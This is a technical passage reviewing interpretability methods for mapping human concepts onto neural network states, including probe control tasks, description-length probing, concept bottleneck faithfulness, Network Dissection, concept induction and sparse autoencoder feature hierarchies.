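A good split limits what a probe can recall, but a flexible probe may still compute the concept for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can learn labels that are unrelated to the concept. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In their control task, every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

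A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% accurate on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, the second could have learned nearly any assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to limit such probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

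Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured the effort that a probe needs. Imagine that two people both have the network's states, and one must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first block of *t*₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

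L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | state),

where the sum runs over all the later labels and p comes from the latest probe. A label that the probe expected with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, and one it gave a probability of 0.5 costs a full bit. A concept that the states encode plainly is cheap, because the probe learns it from the first few blocks.

Voita and Titov used this code and a second one that counts the probe's complexity directly, and the two agreed closely. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy differed only modestly, at 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the second code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases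 and code length in none.

They also compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. Probes on the first of those layers reached 97.8% accuracy with a code length of 209 kilobits for the trained model, and 95.7% with 273 kilobits for the random one. Probes could therefore reach most of the accuracy without any training of those layers. Swap tests have a similar problem with random networks.

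Control tasks have their own weakness. The states contain the word's identity, which alone determines the random tag, so they can contain the answers to a random task, contrary to what Hewitt and Liang's measure assumes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

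Both methods are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length. But researchers now tailor the control to a particular shortcut. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

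The study therefore has two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes on the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Beating this control is more informative than beating a generic random task, but it rules out only position as a shortcut, and the probes may rely on others that the study didn't test.

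### Good task accuracy with the wrong concepts

Some researchers judge a map indirectly, by whether a second program can do a useful task with its output. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of concepts from an input, then bases its answer on those predictions alone. The post-hoc version freezes an already trained network, learns a projection from its states to concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. The projection is the map, and high accuracy on the final task seems to be evidence that the map is faithful.

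Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that it does not. They call a projection π *faithful* if it minimises the expected error

E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ]

over the inputs of the actual task, where f(x) is the network's state on input x, c is the true list of concepts and L is a measure of error. The important part is "over the inputs of the actual task", because projections often come from other data.

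The definition is weak because a projection can have the lowest error of any linear projection and still often be wrong. For example, the linear probe on the raw inputs of the 13-variable network gets at most 12 of 16 cases right. The definition also covers only what the projection reads from the states, not whether the original network uses the concept. Still, a projection that doesn't meet this definition cannot be faithful in the fuller sense.

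Task accuracy misses such failures because the final classifier can undo a meaningless projection. Suppose the state holds two numbers, u and v, and two random "concepts" are a = 0.6u + 0.8v and b = 0.8u − 0.6v. Neither concept means anything, but 0.6a + 0.8b is exactly u and 0.8a − 0.6b is exactly v. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the states lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random projections are almost certainly enough for a classifier to recover the network's original predictions. On standard image benchmarks, projections trained on real concepts only marginally outperformed the same number of random ones.

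Their most informative experiment uses Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that turns true concepts into the right class. The rule cannot adapt to bad concepts, so its errors reveal them. Three of the projections learned from labels from the pretrained models CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO.

| Source of the concept labels | Agreement with training labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
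|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Every trained classifier is nearly perfect, while the fixed rule ranges from perfect to barely above chance (1 in 36, or about 0.03). The second row also shows that held-out tests can mislead, because that projection agreed with 98% of the labels on images like those it had trained on and would have passed any test drawn from the same source.

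The third row shows that wrong labels do not always matter. If random noise flips a quarter of the labels, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so a projection can still learn to separate the two cases at one half. Systematic mistakes don't average out. If a labeller reports a boat whenever there is water, the projection learns to detect water. In the paper's analysis, label errors do no harm if they are uncorrelated with every unit in the state.

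That correlation is not a safe guide on its own. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and so best, average of the three labelling models, at 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet the fixed rule did worst with Grounding DINO's concepts. Grounding DINO's concept accuracy of 0.85 is also misleading. Each object has one shape, one colour and one texture, so a labeller that usually reports a concept as absent will be right about most concepts and still get most objects wrong. Accuracy on whole combinations of concepts is better to report.

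Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the states of the concept images from those of the task images and, if its error rate is ε, compute 2(1 − 2ε). The result is 0 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier always tells them apart. On Elements, it correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy that projections lost when moved between datasets. Anyone who uses labelled examples from elsewhere should run this check first, although a low value does not show that the labels are correct.

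### Matching by distances alone

The most extreme approach uses no labelled examples, so none can leak from the test into the map. The researcher starts with the distances between the listed concepts and the distances between clusters of network states, then looks for the matching of concepts to clusters that makes the two sets of distances agree.

Suppose concepts A, B and C are at distances AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3, and clusters P, Q and R are at the same distances, PQ = 1, QR = 2 and PR = 3. There are six ways to match the concepts to the clusters. The score for each is the sum of the squared differences between the concept distances and the corresponding cluster distances. The last column gives the scores for a second case, in which AB = BC = 1 and AC = 2, and likewise PQ = QR = 1 and PR = 2.

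| A, B, C matched to | Mismatch, distances 1, 2, 3 | Mismatch, distances 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 0 | 0 |
| R, Q, P | 2 | 0 |
| Q, P, R | 2 | 2 |
| Q, R, P | 6 | 2 |
| R, P, Q | 6 | 2 |
| P, R, Q | 8 | 2 |

In the first case only one matching fits perfectly, but in the second, swapping A and C gives an equally good fit, so no amount of distance data can distinguish them. Small measurement errors can also lead to the wrong matching, even without a symmetry. If the measured distances for the first set of clusters were PQ = 1.6 and QR = 1.4, the correct matching would have a mismatch of 0.72, and the one that swaps A and C would be chosen because its mismatch is only 0.32.

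The idea comes from cognitive science. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using Relations within Conceptual Systems to Translate across Conceptual Systems*, wrote a program that matches the concepts of two people or theories using the similarities among concepts within each system. Each possible pairing gains support from other pairings when the distances between their concepts agree across the two systems, and loses support to rival pairings. Information from outside the two systems combined well with these internal similarities.

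In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2020) applied the idea to concepts derived from text, images and audio. They found that alignment becomes easier with more concepts and more systems, because each concept then has a more distinctive pattern of distances to the others.

More concepts also mean more candidates. Ten concepts have 3,628,800 possible matchings, which a computer checking a million per second gets through in under four seconds. Twenty concepts would take it about 77,000 years, so larger problems need approximate methods. *Gromov-Wasserstein matching* replaces the one-to-one assignment with a table T, in which T(i, k) is the share of concept i that goes to cluster k. It looks for the table that minimises

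Σ (d(i, j) − e(k, l))² T(i, k) T(j, l),

where d is the distance between two concepts, e is the distance between two clusters, and each row and column of T has a fixed total. This allows a concept to spread over several clusters, but a search for the best table can get stuck on one that is merely better than its neighbours.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, kept the one-to-one version and developed a better approximate search for it. They matched image categories to words using only distances within a vision model and within a language model, with no paired images and text. This worked for many sets of categories they tried, and they used it to build an image classifier without any labelled images that was more accurate than guessing. However, the method depends on choosing categories with distinctive distances, and a fixed ontology may not contain such categories.

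A good fit is also weak evidence after such a large search. Ten concepts have 45 distances between them, and two sets of ten can be matched in 3,628,800 ways. Even if the sets were unrelated, the best matching would show a correlation of about 0.65 between their distances, by a rough calculation that treats the distances and the matchings as independent. A researcher should therefore run the same search on scrambled distances and report the best correlation it finds there.

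Holding back a few labels until the matching is frozen allows a much stronger test. A random matching of ten concepts gets one right on average and has only about a 2% chance of getting four or more right. The problem with coordinates remains, since rescaling a unit can change the distances without changing what the network does.

### When theory predicts the distances

Sometimes a theory predicts what the distances should be. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained small networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from artificial processes with known hidden workings. An ideal observer of such a process would hold a *belief state*, which summarises everything the symbols so far reveal about those to come. A process called Mess3 has three hidden states, so the belief state is a list of three probabilities,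 which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Two other processes cannot be described classically with a finite number of hidden states, but their belief states fit into two or three dimensions using the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it.

The researchers fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from a network's states to the belief states. They then took pairs of sequences and compared the angle between the two mapped states with the angle that theory predicts. The angles agreed almost perfectly, with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. They also tested a rival theory, in which beliefs depend only on the last three symbols. Its R² was 0.50 to 0.88 for Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 for the quantum process and 0.36 for the third process.

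This is less independent than it sounds, because the map was trained to reproduce the belief states, and any map that does so accurately will also get the angles right. The final fit also used every sequence. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the data, was used only to choose one setting of the fitting procedure. The rival was also harder to fit, since for the quantum process it required fitting 64 numbers instead of three.

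Two facts suggest that overfitting is not the whole explanation. The map has 257 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the belief state, far fewer than the 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight symbols with a three-symbol alphabet, or the 87,380 with four. The same procedure also fitted untrained networks poorly, so the structure comes from training. A cleaner test would be to fit the map on some sequences, freeze it, and compare the angles among sequences not used in the fit.

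## Attaching ontology classes to single units

Researchers can also build a map by finding what makes a single unit respond strongly and labeling that unit with the concept that fits best, such as "dog" or "crosswalk". This method doesn't require training a classifier or matching distances, and the resulting map is easy to read. But it finds only concepts that the network stores in single units, and the example of the tilted axes showed that a network need not store concepts this way.

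### Overlap with labelled image regions

The classic method dates from 2017, when Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled the units of convolutional networks. In these image networks, a unit repeats the same calculation at every location in the picture, so its response is a grid of numbers, or activation map. The concepts came from Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method has five steps:

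1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's region and the concept's region, and divide by the number that lie in either. This is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
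5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's region has 100 pixels, of which 60 show cats, 30 show dogs and 10 show something else. The images contain 90 cat pixels and 90 dog pixels in total. For "cat", the overlap is 60 and the union is 100 + 90 − 60 = 130, so the IoU is 0.46. For "dog", the IoU is 30/160, or 0.19, so the unit gets the label "cat".

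The pass mark of 0.04 is low. If the two regions are equally large, they reach it by sharing only about 8% of their pixels. Ten example units on the project page of Bau and colleagues score between 0.09 and 0.29, but even at 0.29, regions of equal size share less than half of their pixels. The score also depends on how common a concept is. A unit's region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so for a concept that covers 20% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, however well the unit detects it.

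The method also picks the best of more than 1,000 concepts and scores it on the same images, so a match can arise by luck. As a check, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches to which units responded most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human-written ones. These figures cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human label.

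Another experiment tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do, by randomly rotating the coordinates of a layer with 256 units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with single units. This supports labelling units, though the same steps can label learned directions, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

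A unit scores badly if it detects something missing from the label set, Broden. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method can assign only individual concepts, not combinations of them.

### Passing labels up the is-a links

Network Dissection treats its labels as unrelated. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu) linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database of English word meanings with is-a links. WordNet places cats and dogs under "animal", so every cat or dog pixel is also an animal pixel, although nobody labelled it as one. This raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177.

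In the example above, "animal" becomes a third candidate for the unit:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels shared with the unit's region | IoU | Share of the concept's pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 60 | 60/130 = 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 90 | 30 | 30/160 = 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Animal | 180 | 90 | 90/190 = 0.47 | 0.50 |

"Animal" has a slightly higher IoU than "cat", but this label hides the fact that the unit responds more to cats. The last column is the score that Massidda and Bacciu propose for units that respond to several concepts. It does not penalize a concept when the unit also responds to other things. But if the regions of cats and dogs don't overlap, the score for "animal" is the average of their scores, weighted by region size, so a general concept can never score higher than its best-scoring subconcept.

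The choice of score can change a unit's label. For one unit in ResNet-18, "house" had the highest IoU, at 0.098, while "shelter" and "building" fell below the 0.04 threshold. "Bandstand" (0.63) and "pavilion" (0.57) were highest on the other score.

In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts matched to units by IoU came from labels passed up the ontology's links. The researchers built the link from cats to animals into the labels, so this result doesn't show that the network itself places cats under animals.

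Labelling units also leaves open whether the network uses them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection does not show whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept. Massidda and Bacciu tried removing whole groups of units with related labels. When they switched off 27 AlexNet units with six clothing labels, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on clothing shops and 5 on dressing rooms, but changed little on most of the 365 scene types. Switching off only the units for "jersey" lowered accuracy on clothing shops by 5 points and also affected castles. This is some evidence that the network uses the labelled units, but the comparison switched off fewer units, and it would have been fairer to switch off 27 units with unrelated labels.

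### Concept induction

Labelling images pixel by pixel is expensive. *Concept induction* needs only a list of the objects in each image, and a logical reasoner then searches an ontology for a description that fits the unit. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a network that sorts pictures into ten types of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper. They labelled the 64 units of its last hidden layer, treating each unit as follows:

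1. Run the network on 1,370 images and find the unit's highest activation.
2. Take the images that reach at least 80% of this maximum as positive examples and those that reach at most 20% as negative examples. Leave out the rest.
3. Link each image to the ontology through its objects, so that a picture with a door falls under the class "door". The ontology is a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
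4. Let a program called ECII search for an expression that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones.

A perfect expression seldom exists, so ECII ranks the candidates by *coverage*:

coverage(E) = (positives that fit E + negatives that do not fit E) / (all positives and negatives).

The best expression for unit 1 was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Some labels combine two classes, such as "mountain, bushes", which applies only to images that contain both.

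Most of the two million classes never apply as labels, because an image can fall only under the classes of its listed objects and the classes above them. The search also depends on the pool of images. If every crosswalk in the pool appears next to parked cars, no search can determine which of the two the unit responds to.

High coverage is weak evidence too, because the positive sets were much smaller than the negative ones. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, an expression that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.98. In the study, every unit's best expression had a coverage of at least 0.961, including several that failed completely on new images.

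### Confirmation on new images

Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a hypothesis. They searched Google Images for the label, ran the network on 80% of the pictures and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of those pictures activated the unit. For "cross walk", they collected 233 pictures and used 186 in this step. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated unit 1, compared with 28.9% of the pictures collected for other labels.

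The crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the unit were mostly computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. Some pictures from other searches also activated the unit, and these showed bushes or other parts of roads. A label can therefore fail the test because the new images differ in style, or pass it even though the unit also responds to many other things.

Twenty units had confirmed labels. At the other extreme, "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures activated its unit. "Fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990, but only 5.7% of the pictures activated its unit. A linear classifier trained on all 64 units still recognised fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy on test images, so the layer did hold information about the concept, but not in the unit that got the label.

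Labels were probably easier to confirm than the study's stated rule implies. According to its tables, a picture activates a unit when the unit reaches 80% of its maximum, but the numbers don't fit this rule. For the unit labelled "night table", 55.7% of the other pictures counted as activating it, although their median activation was 0.35. The threshold must have been 0.35 or lower, which is far below 80% of the maximum, since the median for pictures of night tables was 2.50. Counting any activation above zero would fit the figures. If that is what happened, a confirmed label means only that the unit's activation is rarely zero when the concept is present.

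The statistical test doesn't depend on this threshold, so it is the better evidence. It applies the Mann-Whitney U test to the 20% of pictures held back from the first step. The test ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit and checks whether pictures of the concept rank higher than chance would explain. For unit 1, the median activation was 4.13 for crosswalks and 0 for other pictures, with p below 0.00001. Nineteen of the 20 confirmed labels passed. The exception was "building", where pictures of other things activated the unit almost as often as pictures of buildings did.

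Of the 64 units, 19 received a validated label, or 19 of 50 excluding the 14 units that no image activated. Passing validation doesn't make a unit selective. For 13 of the 20 confirmed units, more than half of the pictures of other things also activated the unit. The unit for "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways, responded to 85% of the pictures of other things.

### Three labels for one unit

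Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two methods that use no ontology. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find which of the 20,000 most common English words best matches the images that activate a unit. It needs no list of objects. For the other method, they gave the language model GPT-4 the objects in the positive and negative images and asked what set the positive ones apart. They then put all the labels through the same tests.

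| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Units that also pass the statistical test | Different labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 26 | 14 |

The published totals differ slightly. They include only 25 units for GPT-4, because one p-value appears as 0.164 when its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016. The total of 19 different labels for concept induction includes "skyscraper" twice, and the total of 12 for GPT-4 omits two labels that passed on other units.

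Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best because it produced the most high-quality concepts and its reasoning is open to inspection. But GPT-4 found passing labels for more units. Most of its labels name whole scenes, such as "bathroom" and "street scene", which units just before the output of a scene classifier could plausibly represent. Concept induction couldn't easily produce these labels, because the researchers linked images to the ontology only through objects.

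The tests can't settle which kind of label is right. Unit 3 got a different label from each method, and all three passed:

| Method | Label for unit 3 | Pictures of the label that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | Night table | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Dresser | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | Bedroom | 97.6% | 63.0% |

Pictures of night tables usually show bedrooms, so a unit that responds to bedrooms would be mistaken for one that responds to night tables. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need pictures of night tables in shops and of bedrooms without night tables, but an ordinary image search returns few of either.

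### Other images, text and sound

The method has since worked on other data. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated it with a different network and image collection. Das, Dalal and Hitzler, in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, extended it to text, and Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, to sound. The audio paper compares the results:

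| Study | Data | Units examined | Units with a validated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | Scenes (ADE20K) | 64 | 19 (30%) |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | Scenes (SUN2012) | 64 | 29 (45%) |
| Das and colleagues | Text | 64 | 23 (36%) |
| Das and Hitzler | Music genres | 32 | 7 (22%) |
| Das and Hitzler | Musical instruments | 32 | 9 (28%) |

The second image study has the highest share, but its units overlap a lot. Six of them have the label "snowy mountain", and a seventh has "snow, mountain". Snowy mountains were also one of the ten scene types the network had learned to recognise, so these labels partly repeat the network's output categories.

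The audio networks took 57 measurements of each three-second clip as input, such as its loudness and how its energy was spread across frequencies. Das and Hitzler turned high and low values of some of these measurements into tags such as "loud", "soft", "bright" and "dark", and searched for combinations of tags. A label like "noisy and soft" therefore describes the network's input rather than an object that appears alongside it. But the ontology was a list of tags with no is-a links, and some expressions were hard to interpret, such as "crisp and ((loud and slow) or (not rich))".

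The audio results also rest on easier tests. A clip counted as a positive example at 60% of the unit's maximum activation instead of 80%, and a label passed if at least half of its clips activated the unit. The first test used ten clips per unit, so a label whose clips activate the unit only 30% of the time would have about a 15% chance of passing. The percentages in the table therefore don't show that sound is nearly as easy to label as images.

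### Visual properties instead of objects

An object's name doesn't show which of the object's visual properties a unit with that label responds to. A unit labeled "crosswalk", for example, may respond to any pattern of parallel stripes. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) replaced object names with measurements of edges, textures and other visual properties, divided each measurement's range into intervals, and made each interval a class in the ontology.

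The study examined networks that classify crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases, using small patches that mostly showed background. It covered five image collections, four network designs and layers at three depths. There were 105,000 cases, each pairing a unit with a family of measurements. The reasoner found an expression in 77,027 of them, and 48,013 could be tested statistically on held-out images.

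To count as validated, a pair needed both a p-value below 0.05 and a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random image that fits the expression activates the unit more strongly than a random image that doesn't, minus the chance of the reverse. If there are no ties, a value of 0.33 corresponds to about 67% against 33%. Of the 22,332 pairs with a significant p-value, only 13,164 also had a large enough effect, which is 27% of the pairs tested and about 13% of the original cases.

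The average validation rate fell with depth, from 40% in the middle layers to 12% in the deepest. Part of this drop arose because a language model chose which measurements to test at which depth, and it assigned the two most successful families, edges and Gabor filters (which respond to stripes of a given width and direction), only to the middle layers. But the rate for one family of texture measurements, tested at all three depths, also fell, from 55% to 34%. Labels based on simple visual properties therefore seem to suit middle layers better than deep ones.

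The study also shows that a label can be validated without evidence that the network uses the labelled property. In earlier work, networks trained on the WeedCrop collection had classified background patches with 91% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On Oxford's flower collection, accuracy on such patches was 1.7%, where guessing would give 1%. Yet the share of validated pairs was almost the same, 29% for WeedCrop and 28% for the flowers. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi state that these associations don't establish which properties influence the networks' decisions, and they propose changing or removing the properties to find out.

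## Checking whether the hierarchy of concepts survives

Labels on single units don't show whether the relations in an ontology hold inside the network. If one unit stands for "dog" and another for "animal", every input that activates the dog unit should also activate the animal unit. The concept "both red and round" should correspond to the inputs that activate both the red unit and the round unit. Recent studies have tested such relations mostly on learned features, because a network's own units often mix several concepts.

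### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the states of the network under study. It turns each state into the activations of many *features*, usually more than the state has units, and then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. It is trained to copy each state accurately using few features. Researchers hope each feature will then match one concept, even if the network under study spreads that concept over many units.

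In a ReLU SAE, the activation of feature *i* on state x is aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. For both designs, L0 is the average number of active features per input.

### Concepts as sets of examples

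*Formal concept analysis* is a branch of mathematics that builds a hierarchy from a table of examples and features:

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | active | active | – |
| Bat | active | active | active |
| Dog | active | – | active |

A *formal concept* pairs a set of examples with the features they share. The set must include every example that has all those features, and the features must include everything the examples have in common. This table has four formal concepts:

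- robin, bat and dog, with feature 1
- robin and bat, with features 1 and 2
- bat and dog, with features 1 and 3
- bat, with all three features

The formal concepts form a *lattice* under inclusion, with the full set at the top, the two pairs in the middle and the bat alone at the bottom. The *meet* of two formal concepts contains the examples they share, so the meet of the two pairs contains only the bat. If feature 2 means "flies" and feature 3 means "mammal", that meet is the concept "flying mammal".

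To place a human concept in the lattice, we collect the features that all its examples share, and then all the examples that have those features. The mammals, the bat and the dog, share features 1 and 3, and no other animal has both. The only bird, the robin, has features 1 and 2, but the bat has those too, so the features can't distinguish birds from flying animals in general.

This procedure preserves every is-a link automatically. If every A is a B, the As have all the features that the Bs share, so A's place in the lattice always falls within B's. This would be true even if the table were filled in at random, so it isn't evidence about a network.

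### Mapping 1,628 concepts

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They recorded the model's state after layer 12 for 168,964 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Most of their 1,628 concepts concern spelling, such as "starts with s" or "has a leading space", and the others come from word lists such as weekdays and months. Spelling gives exact is-a links, since everything that starts with "st" also starts with "s". They tested 36 SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each.

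The exact procedure preserved the links only trivially, because in 96% of the nested pairs it found no node for the larger concept. Zhang and colleagues therefore relaxed it. They looked for features that are active on at least 70% of a concept's tokens, and chose the one that is active on the fewest tokens overall. The tokens that activate this feature are the concept's *node*. If the feature is active on more than half of all tokens, the concept has no node. One set counts as inside another if at least 70% of its tokens are. Under these looser rules, mathematics no longer guarantees that is-a links survive, so the results are informative:

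| Smaller concept inside larger one | Nodes nested the same way | Same node | Neither node inside the other | Larger concept has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 58,104 pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Prefix in letter ("st" in "s") | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random part of a letter's tokens | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in group (weekdays in time) | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
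| Random part of a group's tokens | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

In the few remaining cases, the nesting is reversed. The random parts, which are controls of the same size as the real concepts, usually share a node with the larger concept, so sharing a node mostly means the SAE has no separate feature for the smaller concept. Cases where neither node is inside the other are far more common for real concepts than for random parts, so they need a different explanation.

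In one SAE, for example, the prefix "tw" has the same node as the letter w, and only 6% of that node lies in the node of t. Letter nodes tend to mean "this letter near the start", so words beginning with "tw" activate the features for both t and w, and the w feature is active on fewer tokens. The prefix therefore has two parents in the SAE instead of the one it has in the ontology.

A weaker form of the is-a link did survive. When the larger concept had a node, that node contained the smaller concept's tokens in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of concept. A feature for "starts with t" will therefore usually detect "tw" words, but comparing the nodes would not show that "tw" belongs under "t".

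Conjunctions did worse. When concepts A and B both had nodes, the node for "both A and B" equalled the meet of their nodes in only 0% to 4% of cases. Single features almost never matched a conjunction, but two features together sometimes did. For "leading space and capital letter", the meet was a good match in 36% of the SAEs. Anyone building a map should therefore identify a conjunction from both features and check the result, rather than look for a single feature that represents it.

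The *round-trip test* is stricter. It maps a concept to its node, then maps the node to the smallest human concept that contains at least 70% of the node's contents. Only about 180 of the 58,608 combinations of a concept and an SAE (0.3%) returned to the original concept. For letters, the rate was 6%. Another 37.5% of all combinations returned a broader concept, and none returned a narrower one. For instance, the node for b also contains "getBean" and "listBox".

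More of the hierarchy survived when the mapping started from the SAE's features. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that were active mostly on tokens where a broader feature was also active, and had a language model describe both in words. Of 40 such pairs in which the broader feature was active on under 1% of tokens, 70% passed a test of whether one was a kind of the other. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN both fell under a feature for news media. Of the descriptions of individual features, 46% led back to the feature they described.

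Part of the difference comes from the method, because words can describe almost any set of tokens while an SAE has only a fixed set of features. The two directions also used different sets of concepts. In addition, the 70% applies only to pairs with a narrow upper feature. For 87% of the smaller features, the upper feature was active on more than 10% of all tokens, and only 3% of such pairs passed. At these rates, at most about 12% of all inclusions among features would be real is-a links.

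### Feature absorption

Sparsity can break a hierarchy. Suppose a token's state is p + c, where p means "starts with s", c means "contains st", and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, which total 2. A single feature that points along p + c can rebuild the same state with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower. In a Top-K SAE, using one feature instead of two also leaves room for another.

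Training can therefore produce an "st" feature that also encodes "starts with s", while the "s" feature stays inactive on "st" words. This is called *feature absorption*. A map based only on the "s" feature would wrongly classify "stasis" as not starting with s.

In one of the SAEs, the "s" feature missed 682 test tokens that start with s. Zhang and colleagues attributed 486 of these misses to absorption, including 306 to a single "st" feature. But only 56% of that feature's tokens start with s, and the rest include "RestController" and "estanding". None of the 7,067 absorbing features they found across the SAEs was a subset of the feature it replaced. The concepts only overlapped, whereas researchers usually describe absorption as a specific concept taking over part of a general one.

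The amount of absorption depended heavily on sparsity, so two people could reach opposite conclusions about the same network by choosing different values of L0. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features at L0 = 40, the letter's feature was active in 41% of the cases where a more specific feature was active. This rose to 91% at L0 = 160 and 99% at L0 = 640. At L0 = 640, however, a typical letter feature was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so it no longer identified its own letter.

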